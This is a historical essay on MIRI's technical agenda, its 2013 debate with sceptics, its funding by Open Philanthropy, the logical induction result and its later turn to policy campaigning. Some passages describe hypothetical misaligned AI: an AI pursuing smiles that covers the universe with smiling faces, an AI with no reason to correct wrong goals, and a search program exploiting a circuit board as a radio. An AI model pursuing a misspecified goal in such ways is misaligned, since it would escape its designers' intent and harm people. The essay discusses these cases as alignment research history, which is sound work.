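On 23 December 2014 MIRI gave AI researchers an answer to the question they were asking. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced a paper by Soares and Fallenstein called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI later changed the title, and Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out six topics:

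- how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself;
- how it should work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do;
- how it should reason about logical consequences that it has not had time to work out;
- how it can trust an agent cleverer than itself, which includes the Löbian obstacle;
- how to build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off;
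- how an agent can learn what people value, since nobody can write it all down.

MIRI's researchers chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that matter for safe AI in particular. They also looked for problems that people could not safely leave to later AI systems. A capable AI would have its own reasons to improve its eyesight, for instance, but an AI with the wrong goals might have no reason to correct them.

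Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing would never be enough without theory. They cited an experiment in which a search program, set to design an oscillating circuit, instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody would have discovered this trick in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant. They also expected readers to object that real agents would use probabilities rather than formal logic, and replied that many of the same obstacles had reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

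FLI published the guest post *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015) under Soares's name but introduced it as Muehlhauser's. The post compares MIRI's work to Butler Lampson's simple models of covert channels, which are ways of leaking information from a computer. Lampson's models came two decades before anyone observed a covert channel in use. The example shows that early theory can prove useful, but not how often, because few people remember the simple models that never did.

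### The objections of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, after that year's third workshop, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptics. Karnofsky brought two researchers from Stanford: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Karnofsky began by admitting that the three often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.

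Their most basic disagreement was over proof. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval, Steinhardt held that statistical methods can be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee as long as the next case came from the same source as the tests, but a superintelligent AI would not be such a case, because it could do things it couldn't do during testing. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to make them smile, but that covers the universe with smiling faces once it is powerful enough.

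Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI that confused smiles with happiness would understand the world too poorly to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference perfectly well, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood its goal. An AI can notice and correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but no observation would show it that its values are wrong.

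Steinhardt was right about how advanced AI would be built, since the most capable systems have come from machine learning and not from formal logic. Muehlhauser half expected this, and said at the meeting that the easiest and fastest way to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was betting that safety would need a different design from the ground up. But Yudkowsky's point about testing does not assume that AI is based on formal logic, and it applies at least as much to a trained system whose workings nobody fully understands.

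The two sides were closer than the argument about proof suggests. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a statistical vision system from Google into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, provided that people understood the algorithm and that it formed beliefs but did not choose actions. He wanted something like proof mainly for the part of an AI that modifies itself.

Karnofsky agreed that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought it strange to attempt them now with pure theory when better AI would later provide better tools and something to experiment on. Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop too fast to leave time for this, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build an AI both safe and useful enough to help. The agenda's rule about problems that people can't delegate to AI is much the same answer, but it works only for problems where a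 badly designed assistant could mislead the people relying on it.

Steinhardt and Amodei also thought it fairly plausible that someone would build a system that simply answers questions. Yudkowsky thought a version with no goals of its own might take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. Chatbots that answer questions in plain English arrived far sooner than that, but he meant a much more powerful system with no goals at any level, and people still argue about whether today's systems have goals.

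The last disagreement was about who could do the research, and it directly affected MIRI's recruiting. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked a willingness to choose their subject by its importance, and that anyone who could persuade them would have plenty of good researchers. Steinhardt and Amodei believed a description in ordinary English would be enough, because academics know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought people who could do this were rare, and that MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before handing it to anyone else.

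The complaints Muehlhauser kept hearing partly support Yudkowsky's view, since the researchers wanted more formality. But they also wanted clearer explanations, and Steinhardt thought that MIRI's manner was putting people off. In another conversation in January 2014, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he would start from software errors in the autonomous systems people already rely on (summarised in MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser said he had once drafted a paper along those lines, on "trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited about presenting the problem that way.

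## What Soares kept and what he changed

Soares came to MIRI through the recruiting system Muehlhauser had built. In 2013, while working at Google, he studied textbooks from a course list MIRI published for people who hoped to do its research. He attended his first workshop that December, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. He started in April 2014. In *Introductions*, Soares counted a dozen papers from his time as a researcher, half of them as main author. He had less leadership experience, which came from a robotics team, an entrepreneurs' club, two volunteer theatres and "a startup or two".

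When Soares became director on 1 June 2015, MIRI's research staff fell from four to three. Muehlhauser's advice was to attack the biggest constraint. That was talent, so Soares made growing the research team one of his top priorities. If hiring went well, he expected MIRI to be short of money again by the end of the year.

In his question session on 11 June, Soares said the biggest shift under him would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He added that Muehlhauser would probably have pushed in the same direction after growing the team a bit, and that he had opportunities Muehlhauser hadn't had a year earlier. He was right to be careful about taking credit, because much of what MIRI did over the next 18 months had begun before he took over.

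### What was already under way

Most of those opportunities came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference. In July 2015, MIRI's *An Astounding Year* said that fewer than five people had been working full-time on AI alignment a year earlier. The conference, held in January 2015, brought MIRI, FHI and CSER together with leading academics such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and companies such as Google DeepMind. Soares, who attended as a researcher, expected to have to argue that superintelligent machines were dangerous at all, but found that people quickly agreed there were hard problems ahead and wanted to work on them together.

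An open letter followed the conference, and then Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants run by FLI. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. MIRI's main share was a modest $250,000 over three years for its technical agenda. The conference probably helped MIRI more by making academics willing to talk to it.

MIRI's staff had expected this interest and started preparing for it before the handover. They had arranged six summer workshops, the second of which was ending as Soares took over, and a summer fellows program with CFAR. The technical agenda was also finished.

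Most of the 2015 hires came from the same preparations. Patrick LaVictoire had joined in March. Jessica Taylor accepted her job before Soares became director and started in August. Andrew Critch, who started in September, was probably one of the "researcher or two" whom Soares described in June as well along in the pipeline. MIRI offered Scott Garrabrant a job as a result of the summer events, and he joined in December. He had already proposed conjectures at the first workshop, which ended while Muehlhauser was still director.

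Counting these four but not Soares, the research team had six people at the end of the year. In his review of 2015, Bourgon (2016) called this a doubling from three. He also wrote that MIRI had been planning since 2014 to grow the team, and that the response to Bostrom's book and the conference suggested it could grow faster. So Soares carried out a plan he had inherited, and events outside MIRI allowed him to do it faster.

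### Five plans in place of one

The summer fundraiser was more clearly his own. Muehlhauser had published a strategic plan in mid-2014, but MIRI published none in mid-2015. Instead, Soares (2015) told donors what MIRI would do at each of five funding levels:

- **$250,000:** hire one to three more researchers.
- **$500,000:** grow to ten core researchers over the year, and perhaps hire one or two specialists in type theory, a subject between mathematics and computer science.
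- **$1.5 million:** recruit top mathematicians from around the world and offer better pay.
- **$3 million:** improve equipment, run specialised conferences and build up reserves.
- **$6 million:** start a second research team with a different approach to alignment.

He also dropped the usual matching offer, and the large donors who would have matched other people's gifts gave directly. MIRI raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400. This was its biggest fundraiser up to then, and it passed the first two targets.

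The format suited a year in which nobody could tell how long the new interest in AI would last. It also protected Soares from the embarrassment Muehlhauser had suffered over his $1.7 million goal, because MIRI would have had a plan for almost any total. But MIRI did not follow the plan it had funded. It finished 2015 with six core researchers instead of ten, and slowed hiring in the first half of 2016 to train the people it had.

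MIRI raised $1,584,109 in 2015, 28% more than in 2014. Without $166,943 in FLI grants and a one-time anonymous gift of $219,000, the total would have been slightly below 2014's, but Soares also had to make up for donations from Peter Thiel, who stopped giving in 2015.

### Academics, operations and machine learning

Soares made some progress with academics. Russell and Bart Selman, another senior AI researcher, became MIRI's research advisers in the summer of 2015. In 2016 MIRI held a three-week series of talks that drew more than fifty researchers, and it had papers accepted at UAI, a more prestigious conference than most where it had published. Bourgon rated MIRI's progress on publishing in elite venues as "moderate (but not great)".

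Soares kept the operations staff Muehlhauser had assembled and gave them more authority. In March 2016 MIRI made Bourgon chief operating officer and second-in-command (MIRI, 2016). Bourgon thought the change of director had gone smoothly and took this as a sign that the organisation was robust. He was not a neutral judge, but MIRI did hire four researchers and move to larger offices in the same year.

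In May 2016, MIRI widened its research program by announcing a second agenda, led by Taylor, on systems developed from present-day machine learning. That October, in MIRI's (2016) question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Soares denied that this was a change of strategy. He thought new researchers had naturally brought their own views of the problem. His colleague Rob Bensinger estimated that MIRI spent about six hours on research for each hour on outreach, which he thought was probably close to what Muehlhauser and others had wanted in 2013. This is good evidence of continuity, because Bensinger was answering a question about the 2013 plan and had no obvious reason to credit Muehlhauser with a balance that Soares had chosen.

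### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result of these years is about how to reason without time to work out all the mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic should therefore be certain of every theorem, which is impossible for any person or computer. But someone who hasn't computed the trillionth digit of π can sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. One goal of the 2014 agenda was a general theory of such judgements.

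Such probabilities should meet at least two requirements. They should respect known logical relations, so if a program can't output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1. They should also follow patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π a reasoner comes to expect 8 as often as 3. By early 2016 MIRI's researchers had one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Garrabrant then found a way to meet both. (Bourgon said that the idea came to him on his walk to work.)

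Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price each day is the statement's probability that day. A computer keeps proving theorems while the market runs. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices form a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

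Both requirements follow from this condition. Suppose shares in "the program outputs 3" and "the program outputs 7" keep costing 60 cents each after a proof that the two statements can't both be true. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will never owe more than $1, so it gains at least 20 cents and can keep repeating the trade. The condition forbids prices that allow this forever.

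Or suppose that shares in statements like "this distant digit of π is 7" all cost 30 cents. If the digits behave as if random, a trader who sells all these shares pays $1 on about a tenth of them and gains 20 cents a share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, even for digits that nobody has computed yet. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor also learns to trust its own later probabilities, which makes the result relevant to the Löbian obstacle.

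The paper "Logical Induction" includes an algorithm that satisfies the condition. Each day it finds prices at which the traders included so far can't gain as a group. It is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

Soares called the result serious progress on two, or maybe three, of the big problems he had named in 2015. He had said then that he would be thrilled by such progress on any of them within five years, and it took MIRI little more than one. Soares deserves some of the credit because he was a co-author and ran the institute that employed Garrabrant. But both the problem and the workshops through which MIRI recruited Garrabrant came from the agenda written under Muehlhauser.

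### What Open Philanthropy thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI sent them five recent results, including an unpublished version of logical induction. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers reviewed the other four. Two of the advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had argued against MIRI's approach in October 2013. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

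Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. Open Philanthropy's staff compared all the work reviewed to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The reviewers did admire one paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about a theorem prover that can reason about itself. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and has taken AI well along that path in the ten years since.

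The review had weaknesses. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. This prediction was convenient for MIRI, but it might have been true. The sample favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

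Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for making the grant included uncertainty about its own judgement, MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. A year after Soares had named more academic engagement as his biggest change, Open Philanthropy still worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and communicated undiplomatically.

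Logical induction helped change this funder's mind. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine-learning researcher, whom it does not name, had reviewed the result very positively. The staff were still sceptical because of most of their advisers' opinions, but they now saw a stronger case that MIRI's work had some chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

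| Date | General support for MIRI | Who assessed it or set the amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Nick Beckstead, as investigator |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | A committee |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | The same committee |

Including $150,000 for a retraining project in 2018, these grants total about $14.76 million. An EA Forum reference page similarly put the total at "almost $15 million" by June 2022. By 2020, the grants covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020).

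Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy throughout this period, but the grant pages do not mention him. In late 2016 he wrote that he had taken no part in thinking through or deciding that year's grant to MIRI, though he had donated to MIRI himself, which fits the promise in his farewell letter. For the two later grants, Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a group of staff and outside advisers who each voted on how to divide a budget, and the average of their votes set each grant. It does not name the members, so he could have been one, but there is no evidence that he was. The written reasons for the 2017 increase are enough to explain it without his influence.

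### From private research to public campaigning

Soares broke most clearly with Muehlhauser's strategy about two years after taking over. In December 2017, MIRI planned to hire around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to rise from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019 (MIRI 2017). Turnover among researchers had been higher than expected, and MIRI had added fewer people that year than it had budgeted for.

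The engineers were to help with a new kind of research, which Soares (2018) described in *2018 Update* as a search for new foundations for building AI that people could understand from the start. These foundations would replace gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. He called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun an earlier version around 2015. The 2014 agenda continued alongside this work.

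MIRI also decided to keep new results private by default, as it told supporters in its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018). Muehlhauser's team had favoured mathematics in 2013 partly because academics could take it up, but academics couldn't build on private results. The policy was also hard to reconcile with Soares's hope of engaging with academia. In 2015 he had recognised that MIRI's work might speed up dangerous AI, but he thought then that the risk was worth taking. By 2018 he was also spending little time writing papers.

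Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the new research was working. Open Philanthropy made its 2019 and 2020 grants, including its largest to MIRI, after MIRI had adopted the secrecy policy and was publishing less of its research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

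In 2023 Bourgon became chief executive, on trial from February and officially in June. Soares became MIRI's president and Yudkowsky chair of the board (MIRI 2023). Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful ways forward. In a discussion of the announcement, Bourgon said he thought it had been hard on the staff that both the chief executive and the founder showed their despair so openly, and that he considered himself better suited to some parts of managing people. The board took a risk in 2015 by choosing a director who had never run an organisation professionally, but even an experienced manager would have struggled to maintain morale after losing faith in the main research.

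In January 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research (MIRI 2024). Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had concluded that technical work would probably come too late, and the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about AI better than the leaders expected. This reversed Muehlhauser's 2013 decision to cut outreach, but conditions had also changed, since ChatGPT had given millions of people a reason to think about AI. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should concentrate on technical work useful to regulators.

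Later in 2024, according to a member of its communications team on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI was doing much less alignment research and had a new team for technical governance, which studies how to make rules on AI work in practice. That December, MIRI had enough money in reserve for about two years.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for an international halt. MIRI's top leadership has not changed since then. In mid-2026 the Institute for Security and Technology still listed Malo Bourgon as MIRI's chief executive and as a member of the executive committee of a project on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons.
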